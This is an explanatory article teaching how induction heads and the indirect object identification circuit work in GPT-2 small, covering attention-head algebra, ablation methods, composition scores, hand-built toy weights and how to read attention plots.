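# Induction heads and indirect object identification in GPT-2 small as classroom circuits

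## What a student needs to know before opening GPT-2 small

Induction heads and the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit are two small mechanisms inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, then at the next A it raises the model's score for B. The IOI circuit is the set of parts that GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Both come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists both among its few examples of well-understood circuits. Courses use them as first exercises. The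 *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the TransformerLens software library, retraces the IOI analysis step by step. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, a post on course design, ARENA's IOI exercises are meant to show people what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like.

### Tokens and logits

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the vocabulary size as 50,257 and the longest input as 1,024 tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The space before a word is part of its token, so " Mary" with the space and "Mary" without it are different tokens. A common mistake is to look up the score of "Mary" when the intended token is " Mary".

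At every position in the text, the model gives each vocabulary entry a score, called a logit, as the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. On a variant of the Mary and John sentence in which John hands over a bottle of milk, the TransformerLens notebook prints a logit of 18.09 for " Mary" (a probability of 70.07%) and 15.35 for " John" (4.54%).

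The logit of 18.09 means little alone, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Here the difference is 2.74, so the model gives " Mary" about 15 times the probability of " John" (e^2.74 ≈ 15). Most experiments on the IOI circuit use this logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the other name's, as their score.

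### The residual stream

Between tokens and logits, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It begins as the sum of two vectors from lookup tables, one for the token and one for its place in the text. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers then reads the vector and adds something to it, in two steps:

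$$x' = x + \sum_{j=0}^{11} h_j(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + m(x')$$

Here $h_j$ is the output of attention head $j$ (each layer has 12 heads) and $m$ is the output of the layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix maps the 768 numbers to 50,257 logits.

Each layer changes the vector only by adding to it, so the final vector at a position is exactly the starting vector plus the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs (plus some constant bias terms). A researcher can isolate any one part of this sum and study what it contributed, and much of the work on both circuits relies on this. Information that one head writes stays available to all later layers unless a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and neurons do roughly that.

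An MLP works on each position separately. It maps the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768. Only attention heads move information between positions, and in GPT-2 they move it only forward, so the vector at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens.

Layer normalisation rescales a copy of the residual vector before each attention step, each MLP and the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each number. Only the division is nonlinear, and it makes a head's effect on the logits depend on the size of the other terms added into the residual vector. Elhage and colleagues fold the other steps into the neighbouring weight matrices and treat the division as a variable rescaling. The TransformerLens notebook loads GPT-2 small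 with this folding switched on, so the weights differ from the original release but the predictions are the same.

### One attention head

A head has four weight matrices. The companion exercises to the framework paper, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, start with an outline of the transformer architecture and then a description of a single head in terms of these four, which is a fair test of readiness for what follows. Write $x_i$ for the residual vector at position $i$, after normalisation. The head computes three shorter vectors from it, each 64 numbers long:

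$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. To determine how much position $i$ takes from an earlier position $j$ (or from itself), the head multiplies the query at $i$ by the key at $j$, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This dot product is the attention score. GPT-2 also divides it by 8, the square root of 64, but the formulas here leave out that constant.

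A softmax over all positions up to $i$ turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. Suppose a head at the third token has scores of 3, 1 and 1 for the first, second and third tokens. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A head "attends" from one position to another when the weight between them is large. The grid of weights, with one row for each receiving position, is the head's attention pattern.

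The head then averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to full width with its fourth matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The model adds these 768 numbers to the residual stream at position $i$.

Four matrices are more than one needs for understanding a head. The query and key matrices affect the output only through the score, $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, so only their product counts. One could rotate all queries and keys by the same angle and the head would behave identically, which is why nobody tries to interpret the individual entries of a query. The value and output matrices likewise act only as a product. That leaves two matrices per head:

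$$W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes when it attends there. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ have shape 64 × 768 and $W_O$ has shape 768 × 64, so the products $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ are both 768 × 768. Because the inner dimension is 64, each product has rank at most 64, and a head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream.

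The split is useful because it lets a student study where a head attends separately from what it passes on. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it attends to, and two positions that give the same weight to the same source receive the same thing from it. For instance, a student can check from $W_{OV}$ whether a head copies whatever it attends to, without knowing where it attends.

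Two points of notation cause trouble. The framework paper often includes the embedding and unembedding matrices in its QK and OV circuits, which then map vocabulary to vocabulary and have about 2.5 billion entries each. Nanda's glossary, like the TransformerLens library, writes the query, key and value matrices as 768 × 64, the transpose of the shape above, which reverses the order of the products, so $W_{QK}$ becomes $W_Q W_K^T$. A student who uses the wrong convention when moving between paper and code gets either a shape error or, worse, a meaningless 64 × 64 matrix.

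Heads are named layer.head, with both numbers starting at zero, so the first head is 0.0 and the last is 11.11. Head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. Heads within a layer run in parallel and cannot use one another's output, but a head in layer 9 can use the output of layers 0 to 8.

### The sentence with two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the paper that mapped the IOI circuit, take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as their running example. The opening clause introduces two people. The main clause repeats one of them as its subject, and the natural next word is the other, the indirect object. The sentence has 14 tokens, and the positions that matter have names:

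| Name | Token | Place, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| IO (indirect object) | " Mary" | 1 |
| S1 (subject, first occurrence) | " John" | 3 |
| S2 (subject, second occurrence) | " John" | 9 |
| END (last token) | " to" | 13 |

The model predicts the missing name at END, so the logits at that position are the ones to read. The earlier " to", at place 5 after "went", has no special role. The token right after S1, here " went", is called S1+1. Many notebooks put a start-of-text token before the prompt, which adds one to every place number in the table. The TransformerLens notebook does this even though GPT-2 was trained without one, on the grounds that it often makes the model's behaviour more stable.

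Wang and colleagues generate their test sentences from 15 templates with slots for names, places and objects, and every word that fills a slot is a single token. In the templates, A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the names in the order A, B, B, and the correct completion, Mary, adds a final A, so the pattern is called ABBA. Swapping the first two names gives a BABA sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct completion is still Mary.

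A dataset needs both orders because either one alone allows a shortcut. If every sentence were ABBA, a model could score perfectly by repeating the first name, without checking which name occurs twice. Repeating the second name would work equally well if every sentence were BABA. On an even mixture, each rule is right half the time.

The TransformerLens notebook instead gets both orders by keeping the opening clause and changing who does the giving, so that each name is the right answer once. This also cancels a preference for particular names. The model's final layer normalisation raises the logit of " John" by 1 relative to " Mary" regardless of the sentence, which increases the logit difference in one version and reduces it by the same amount in the other.

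### Circuits and ablations

The QK and OV circuits are matrix products inside a single head, but the word "circuit" in "the IOI circuit" refers to a larger structure. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They count the same head at different token positions as separate nodes. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) describe circuits as minimal subgraphs, which means a circuit can have no unnecessary parts, and Nanda calls the term "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined".

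A claim about a circuit is always about a particular set of inputs, even when a paper leaves them implicit. Nainani and colleagues point out that researchers typically find circuits using one narrow prompt format. For IOI, the inputs are filled-in sentence templates, and a head's role in the circuit is what it does on those sentences. The same head may do something else on a recipe or a page of code.

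We also need to test whether a proposed circuit is responsible for a behavior. The usual test is to remove every component outside the circuit and see whether the model still behaves the same way. We can also remove a component inside the circuit and see how the behavior changes. Removing a component means running the model but replacing that component's output with something uninformative. Researchers call this ablation (Wang and colleagues call it "knockout") and can choose among several kinds of replacement.

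Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input, usually drawn at random.

The choice of replacement value affects the result. Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and used means instead. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so the reference set must be chosen carefully. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would keep the information that some name occurs twice, which is part of what the task depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore average over ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three different names. They compute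 a separate mean for each template because the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. An average can also be a vector that the component never produces on any real input. Resampling avoids this, but its result depends on which replacement input is drawn, so experimenters repeat it over many draws.

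## How two attention layers make an induction head

On the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token, an induction head attends from the second A back to B and raises B's logit. B is the right target only because the token before it was A. A head in a model's first layer computes the key at B's position from only B and its place in the text, so that key contains no information about the preceding A.

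### Why one layer is not enough

In the sequence A B C D A, B follows the first A, so an induction head should attend from the last A to B. In C B A D A, D follows the first A, so the head should attend to D instead. But counting from 0, both sequences have B at position 1, D at position 3 and A at position 4. The score a first-layer head gives to a pair of positions depends only on the two tokens and their positions, so it can't score B higher than D in the first sequence and D higher than B in the second.

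Several heads together might get round this, each passing on part of the sequence for a later nonlinear step to process. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to the input length $n$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the width of the vectors and $p$ is the number of bits of precision. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, a constant width, and precision that grows with the logarithm of $n$.

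The proof uses the transformer to send a message from Alice to Bob. Alice holds $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$. Bob holds an index and needs the bit at that index. They build the sequence $e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 \ldots e_k f_k\,?$, where Bob sets the $e$ at his index to "?" and every other $e$ to 0. The bit Bob needs follows the earlier "?", so a model that solves the induction task outputs it at the last position. In a one-layer model, each head's output there is a weighted average over the sequence, and the part that comes from Alice's bits does not depend on where Bob put his "?". Alice can therefore compute her part alone. For each of the $h$ heads, she sends $m$ averaged numbers and one normalising constant, each to about $p$ bits. Bob adds his own part and computes the model's output. Bob must be able to recover any of Alice's bits from the same message, so it must contain at least $k$ bits, and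 $hmp$ must be at least a constant times $k$.

This result describes how the required size grows with input length, so it does not rule out a single layer of realistic size at realistic lengths. For one layer of GPT-2 small at 16 bits of precision, the product of head count, embedding width and precision is about 147,000, while a 1,023-token input requires a message of only 511 bits. Experiments provide better evidence about ordinary training. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier work that found one-layer transformers hard to train on the task and two-layer ones trainable.

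A one-layer model fails at much shorter lengths on a harder, two-hop version of the task. In this version, the model looks up the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, then repeats the lookup with the token it found. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer attention-only transformer with $k$ heads cannot solve the task with $k+1$ hops. For one head and two hops, the proof uses sequences of seven tokens.

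Trained one-layer models use a cruder mechanism. Elhage and colleagues describe their heads as tables of skip-trigrams: an earlier token, the current token, and a next token whose logit goes up. For example, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind". In one of their models, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, raising the logit of whatever token they attended to, at places where that token was statistically likely to come next. This occasionally resembles induction, as when the tokenizer splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" because no space precedes it, and some heads attend from "R" back to an intact " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". However, these heads learned the pairing in training rather than finding it in the text.

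One can also change the architecture so that a single layer suffices. With smeared keys, the model mixes each position's key with the key of the position before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $s$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each head. The key at B's position then contains A, and a query for A can match it. Sanford's proof no longer applies, since Alice cannot compute the keys at her bits without Bob's neighbouring tokens. The Alignment Forum post *using mechanistic interpretability to find in distribution* experiments with smeared keys in one- and two-layer models, on sequences made of a six-letter block repeated four times. A student who copies this set-up should vary the block length. With blocks of exactly six, a head can get every repeated letter right by always attending five positions back, with no matching of tokens at all.

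### A B C A, step by step

A standard transformer uses two layers to get the previous token's identity into the key. In the earlier layer, a previous token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its keys from the residual stream, which includes this information.

A toy model with hand-set weights shows the whole calculation. Let the vocabulary be A, B and C, and let the residual stream have nine numbers. Slots 0 to 2 hold the current token, with a 1 in the slot for that token and 0 in the others. Slots 3 to 5 hold the previous token and start empty. Slots 6 to 8 hold the prediction, and the unembedding reads the logits from them. The previous token head's OV circuit copies slots 0–2 of the position it attends to into slots 3–5 of the receiving position. After the first layer the stream contains:

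| Place | Token | Slots 0–2 (current) | Slots 3–5 (previous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 2 | C | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 3 | A | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |

The induction head takes its query from slots 0–2 and its key from slots 3–5, and its QK circuit gives a score of 5 when they agree. At place 3 the query is A. Only place 1 has A in its previous-token slots, so B's position scores 5 and the other three positions score 0. The softmax gives B's position a weight of

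$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3e^0} = \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 0.98$$

The head's OV circuit copies slots 0–2 of the attended positions into slots 6–8. This writes 0.98 in the slot for B and about 0.02 in total in the other two, so B becomes the top prediction.

The zeros in the first row of the table are a simplification, because attention weights must sum to one. The first token has nothing before it, so the previous-token head can attend only to that token and marks that A as "preceded by A". The induction head then has two equal matches and gives each a weight of about 0.5. Putting a start-of-text token in front gives the first A a real predecessor, which removes the false match, and the weight on B is then 0.974.

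A score of 5 gives the match a weight of 0.98 among four positions, but only 0.13 when there are 1,000 other positions at 0. Getting back to 0.98 then takes a score of about 10.8, and the required score grows with the logarithm of the length of the text. Repeated matches also share the weight. If A occurred earlier both before B and before C, this head attends to B and C equally, whereas Sanford's formal task counts only the most recent occurrence. When nothing matches, a trained induction head must still attend to something. The heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token, where the value vector is small, so they output almost nothing.

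### Queries, keys or values

Composition means that a later head uses an earlier head's output. The output can enter through any of the later head's three inputs, and the kind of composition takes its name from the input. Each kind has its own matrix product:

| Kind | Earlier output enters the later head's | Product | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | query | $(W_{QK}^{\text{late}})^T\, W_{OV}^{\text{early}}$ | where the head attends |
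| K-composition | key | $W_{QK}^{\text{late}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{early}}$ | where the head attends |
| V-composition | value | $W_{OV}^{\text{late}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{early}}$ | what the head moves |

The K-composition product comes straight out of the attention score. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$. After a perfect previous token head, the residual vector there is $e_j + W_{OV}^{\text{early}} e_{j-1}$. Put this on the key side of the later head's score, and leave the query side as the plain embedding $e_i$:

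$$e_i^T W_{QK}^{\text{late}}\, e_j \;+\; e_i^T\, W_{QK}^{\text{late}} W_{OV}^{\text{early}}\, e_{j-1}$$

The left-hand term compares the current token with the token at $j$, as a one-layer model would. The right-hand term compares the current token with the token before $j$, which is the comparison induction needs. In the toy model, the product $W_{QK}^{\text{late}} W_{OV}^{\text{early}}$ is 5 times the identity on slots 0–2, so each token matches itself with strength 5 and no other token.

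Induction of this kind uses K-composition because the key at B's position lacks the fact that A came before, and the previous token head supplies it. The query at the second A already contains A, which is all it needs. If the induction head took the previous token head's output into its query instead, the query would contain C, the token before the second A, and C is unrelated to what follows A.

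The two heads copy different tokens, so they do not V-compose. The previous token head copies A to B's position, and the induction head copies B to the second A. B reaches the induction head's value directly from the embedding, not through the earlier head. V-composition is an easy mistake to make because both heads copy something, which suggests that the first passes a token to the second. If they did V-compose, the induction head would copy the "preceded by A" information from B's position to the second A and raise the logit of A.

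A student can test for K-composition by running the model once, saving the induction head's attention pattern, and then removing the previous token head while forcing the induction head to use the saved pattern. Under K-composition, the prediction of B should mostly survive, because the previous token head affects it only by shaping that pattern.

Loose wording about the match leads to a related mistake in *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial study page for the ARENA course. The page correctly describes the induction head in one place as finding the position whose predecessor was A, but elsewhere describes it as finding "the earlier position with the same predecessor", which is a different algorithm. In the sequence A B C A B, both Bs follow an A. A head that matched predecessor to predecessor would attend from the last B to the earlier B and predict B, when the right answer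 is C.

Elsewhere, V-composition lets two previous token heads in successive layers move information from two tokens back, which neither does alone. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits. To measure how much these pairs mattered in a two-layer model, they froze every attention pattern and cut only the paths that run through two heads' OV circuits. The effect on the model's loss was small. They suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, where the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

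### Scoring composition from the weights

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads, and each pair could compose in three ways. To find the pairs worth a closer look, Elhage and colleagues compute a composition score. For K-composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{late}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{early}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{late}} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{early}} \rVert_F}$$

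and the other two scores use the other two products in the same way. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, a measure of a matrix's overall size. If the earlier head writes to directions that the later head's keys ignore, the product is zero and so is the score. Dividing by the separate norms stops a pair from scoring highly just because its weights are large. In the toy model the K-composition score is $5\sqrt{3} / (5\sqrt{3} \times \sqrt{3}) \approx 0.58$, and the Q- and V-composition scores are 0.

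The raw scores need a baseline because two random matrices also overlap a little. For random matrices of width 768, the score is near $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. Even a perfect overlap can score only $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, which happens when each head uses 64 directions and scales them all equally, and the later head reads exactly the directions that the earlier one writes. The score can reach 1 only if both matrices act along a single matching direction. A score of 0.04 is therefore about what chance gives, while 0.1 may be a strong connection. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, and most pairs of heads in their model then score below zero.

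The published diagram of these scores was wrong at first. The code reordered the matrices in the product to save time, which is harmless when computing eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm. The incorrect scores happened to be high for the link between a previous token head and an induction head and to filter out other composition, so the diagram made the model look simpler than it was. The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous token head, along with other composition. Two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens, which presumably lets them match on more than one preceding token.

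A high composition score shows that two heads can communicate, but not what information passes between them. Multiplying $W_{QK}^{\text{late}}$ by −1 leaves the score unchanged but makes the head avoid the positions it used to match. Elhage and colleagues therefore also examined the eigenvalues of the K-composition term, written as a token-to-token matrix. Positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that tokens match themselves. The induction heads' eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, both for this matching term and for the OV circuits that copy. The researchers had chosen these heads for their large composition scores, which don't depend on sign, so the positive eigenvalues are independent support for the mechanism.

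### The two-layer model in the ARENA course

ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has students find this mechanism in a small trained model. arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, an unofficial companion to the course, loads the model with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 2, attention only |
| Heads per layer | 12 |
| Residual stream width | 768 |
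| Query, key and value width | 64 |
| Vocabulary | 50,278 tokens (GPT-NeoX tokenizer) |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens |
| Layer normalisation | none |
| Positions | "shortformer" |

The script *induction_experiment.py* takes its model-loading code from the same exercises and uses identical settings. The model's widths and head count match GPT-2 small, but it has no MLPs or layer normalisation, so the products of its weight matrices describe it exactly.

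With shortformer positions, the model adds a learned position vector only to the input of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Heads can use position to decide where to attend, but the values contain no position information, so no head can copy a position from one place to another. arena-in-12-weeks reports that induction heads form two to three times earlier in training with this arrangement. According to the TransformerLens library's *further comments* on the option, the cause is uncertain, but it may help to have one available way of building induction instead of two.

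Students usually find the heads first by their attention patterns on repeated random tokens. According to arena-in-12-weeks, heads 1.4 and 1.10 in this model are induction heads and 0.7 is a prominent previous token head. An attention pattern only shows where a head attends on one input. To check that the weights implement the algorithm on any tokens, students need to test whether three matrix products have the right structure. Here $W_E$ is the token embedding, $W_P$ the position vectors and $W_U$ the unembedding.

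1. $W_P^T\, W_{QK}^{0.7}\, W_P$ gives head 0.7's score for each pair of positions. In each row the largest entry should be one place to the left of the diagonal, so that every position attends to the one before.
2. $W_E^T\, W_{QK}^{1.4}\, W_{OV}^{0.7}\, W_E$ gives head 1.4's score between a current token and the token before the attended position. This is K-composition written out from token to token, and the diagonal should dominate.
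3. $W_U\, W_{OV}^{1.4}\, W_E$ gives the effect on every logit of attending to a given token. The diagonal should dominate here as well, because the head copies.

The second and third products map vocabulary to vocabulary, so each would take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Their rank is so low that the TransformerLens class FactoredMatrix can store each as two thin matrices with about 6.4 million entries in total, so nobody needs to compute the full products. A student can multiply out a few thousand columns at a time and count how often the diagonal entry is the largest in its column. TransformerLens notation reverses the order of each product.

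None of the three weight products is likely to be perfectly clean in a model trained on ordinary text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) examined a model trained on only one task. The model, a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer, saw a list of item–label pairs followed by one of the items, and had to predict that item's label. When written out between tokens and positions, as above, each weight product had a single dominant block with one bright diagonal or near-diagonal line. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second matches the current token against what the first layer retrieved, and the output is the token that the second layer retrieved.

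In a further simplified version of the model, Muşat and colleagues proved that under idealised training, 19 numbers are enough to describe how the weights can vary, however large the model is. Only three of these numbers grew large, one for each step of the mechanism. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero and trained only those three, the induction head still formed, and slightly faster. The three steps are therefore enough to produce induction on this task. The result does not show how much else the same heads do in a language model, which has to predict much more than this task requires.

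### Induction by pointer arithmetic

Q-composition is another way to build the same behaviour. In A B C A, with positions numbered 0 to 3, a head in the earlier layer attends from the second A to the first, because the tokens match, and copies the first A's position, 0. The later head adds one to the copied position and uses the result as its query, so it attends to position 1 and copies B. Researchers call this pointer arithmetic because the earlier head passes an address to the later head, which adds to it.

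Adding one to a position sounds like a job for an MLP, but a matrix can do it when positions are coded as waves. Let two of the position vector's numbers at place $n$ be $\cos(\alpha n)$ and $\sin(\alpha n)$. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \cos \alpha n \\ \sin \alpha n \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \alpha (n+1) \\ \sin \alpha (n+1) \end{pmatrix}$$

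The same rotation moves every position vector forward by one position, so a fixed QK circuit can include it. A previous token head can use the reverse rotation. Models that learn their position vectors seem to develop something similar. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* plots the learned vectors of one such model and finds that they lie along a helix.

Pointer arithmetic requires the earlier head to copy a position, so positions must be in the residual stream, where the head's values can include them. GPT-2 small adds positions to the residual stream at the start, so the induction heads in its IOI circuit could use either method. Models with shortformer positions, or with the rotary positions common in newer models, use position only in queries and keys. *induction heads illustrated*, a walkthrough that draws both versions of the circuit, says the Q-composition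 version seems to form less easily even when both are possible.

A transformer can learn to derive positions without position vectors, as a two-layer model did when Nanda trained it to predict the previous token in *Real-Time Research Recording*. The ARENA model still cannot use the pointer method, because layer 0 would have to copy positions and has only token embeddings to copy from. If layer 0 derived positions, only layer 1 could copy them, and using the copy would take a third layer.

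An experimenter can tell the two methods apart by where they store their intermediate result. K-composition stores it at B's position, whether or not A appears again later, while pointer arithmetic stores it at the second A, so it exists only if A repeats.

### Writing the weights by hand

People can read about these mechanisms and wrongly think they understand them. The companion exercises on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread are meant to help readers notice this. After opening questions on the architecture, students write down the individual entries of a head's four matrices so that the head carries out a given algorithm.

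The warm-up exercise is on V-composition. Two previous-token heads in successive layers share a 16-dimensional residual stream, and each has four-dimensional values. The earlier head copies dimensions 0–3 of the previous token into dimensions 8–11. The later head must copy three more dimensions of the previous token and one dimension from two tokens back. It can do this by reading three dimensions the earlier head did not write to, say 4, 5 and 6, and one that it did, say 8. Dimension 8 of the previous token already contains dimension 0 of the token before that, so copying it retrieves information from two tokens back. The product of the two OV circuits has a single nonzero entry, which represents this two-token copy. Together the heads move eight numbers, seven from one token back and one from two, so a model can get the effect of a small "two tokens back" head without devoting a whole head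 to it.

Students next build the pointer version of induction in six parts. They write heads that attend to matching content, to the current position and, by rotation, to the previous position. The head that looks for an earlier copy of the current token is the most likely to surprise them. Any token's content matches itself best, so the head would attend to its own position. To prevent this, students widen the queries and keys from four numbers to eight and use the extra four to lower the current position's score by a tunable amount. The toy model's induction head doesn't have this problem because it compares the current token with the token before each position, so its own position matches only when the same token has just occurred twice in a row.

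In the last exercise, students construct the K-composition version, for models whose values contain no positional information. The nine-slot toy model above provides all of the answer except the QK circuit of the previous token head, which students can reuse from the rotation exercise.

Anyone who finds this too difficult a start can use the gentler sequence of exercises on the blog Fruit of Preterition. Students label parts of the residual stream in words, such as "current token is A", and write the matrices in terms of those labels. They begin with "if the current token is A, write B", then move through "if the previous token is A, write B" and "if A occurred anywhere earlier, write B" to full induction. They try each rule first without positional encoding and then with it. The previous-token rule shows them why positional encoding is needed, because without it a single head cannot tell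 the token just before from any other earlier token.

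## Reading attention patterns, and misreading them

The weight products that identify an induction head are exact only in a model without MLPs or layer normalisation, and GPT-2 small has both. For models with MLPs, whose weights are much harder to analyse, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must raise that token's logit. A student can check the first condition on an attention plot but not the second, and several common misreadings come from forgetting this.

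### What the plot shows

An attention plot is a square grid for one head on one text. Each row is a position that receives information and each column is a position it comes from, so the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ shows the weight $A_{ij}$. Darker cells usually mean larger weights. The upper right triangle is empty because GPT-2 cannot attend to later tokens. Each row sums to 1, but a column can sum to more. If all 33 positions in a 33-token text attend almost entirely to the first token, the first column sums to nearly 33.

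The two axes of an attention pattern are easy to swap. arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box* tells students to name both before indexing, because swapping them reverses which position reads from which. The error is also easy to catch, because a swapped plot has its weight above the diagonal and its rows no longer sum to 1.

GPT-2 small produces 144 of these grids for every prompt, and each grid has 10,000 cells if the prompt is 100 tokens long. Interactive viewers make them manageable. CircuitsVis, written by Alan Cooney, shows a layer's heads side by side. Hovering over a token displays its weights, and clicking locks the selection. BertViz, which Vig (2019) describes in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, draws lines between two columns of tokens and can show thumbnails of every head in the model on one page. It can also show the individual entries of queries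 and keys, though these mean little on their own.

### The same random block twice

The standard exercise runs the model on a block of random tokens repeated once. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot have memorised the sequence. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses ten such sequences, each with a block of 50 tokens, and plots the loss at each position. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so a loss of 0 means the model gave that token a probability of 1.

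The notebook draws its tokens from 9,000 vocabulary entries. No model can average a loss below $\ln 9000 \approx 9.1$ on the first copy, because every token there is an independent draw. GPT-2 small's predictions go from terrible to very good at the halfway point. The first token of the second copy is still unpredictable because nothing has repeated yet, but once that token is in the context, the model can use its earlier occurrence to predict the next one.

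The choice of tokens matters a little. Olsson and colleagues leave out the most and least common ones. A tutorial for the software library Penzai, which runs the same test on Google's Gemma model, warns that uniformly random token IDs tend to confuse the model because they are so unlike natural text.

The fall in loss shows that the model is using the prompt, but not which heads are responsible. To find them, take a block of length $n$. An induction head at a token in the second copy should attend to the token after the earlier copy, which is $n-1$ places back. These cells form a stripe parallel to the diagonal, and their average weight is the induction score:

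$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{second copy}} A_{i,\;i-(n-1)}$$

A perfect head scores 1. With $n = 50$, a head that spreads its weight evenly over every available position scores about 0.014, so 0.3 is far above chance.

Searching GPT-2 small for induction heads with TransformerLens turns up head 5.5, which scores extremely highly, and usually 5.1, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 as well. How many more count depends on the threshold. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also in the IOI circuit. Induction heads in models of this kind usually seem to be in the middle layers. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reports candidates in GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo models mostly from mid-depth onwards, including head 21.20 in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2.

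Published scores are not always comparable. The usual one-line code for the stripe takes a whole diagonal of the grid, which includes two rows from the first copy when there is a start-of-text token in front. As a result, arena-in-12-weeks finds values a few percent lower than the formula above gives, though the ranking of heads stays the same.

The prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues measures the same thing differently. They repeat a block of 25 random tokens four times, put a start-of-text token in front, and average the attention weights on induction targets in earlier copies. Rows in the second, third and fourth copies have one, two and three such targets, respectively. If the average runs over every target cell, even a perfect head scores only 0.5, because each token in the block has three rows, with a total weight of 3, spread over six target cells.

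Their copying score covers the other half of the definition. On 25 random tokens, they multiply the head's output by the unembedding to get its direct effect on the logits, subtract the mean and set negative values to zero. They then compute the attended token's share of the total increase across all the tokens in the sample. After rescaling, the score runs from −1, when only other tokens gain, to 1, when only the attended token does. Because negative values are set to zero, a head that lowers the attended token's logit and a head that only raises unrelated ones can both score −1.

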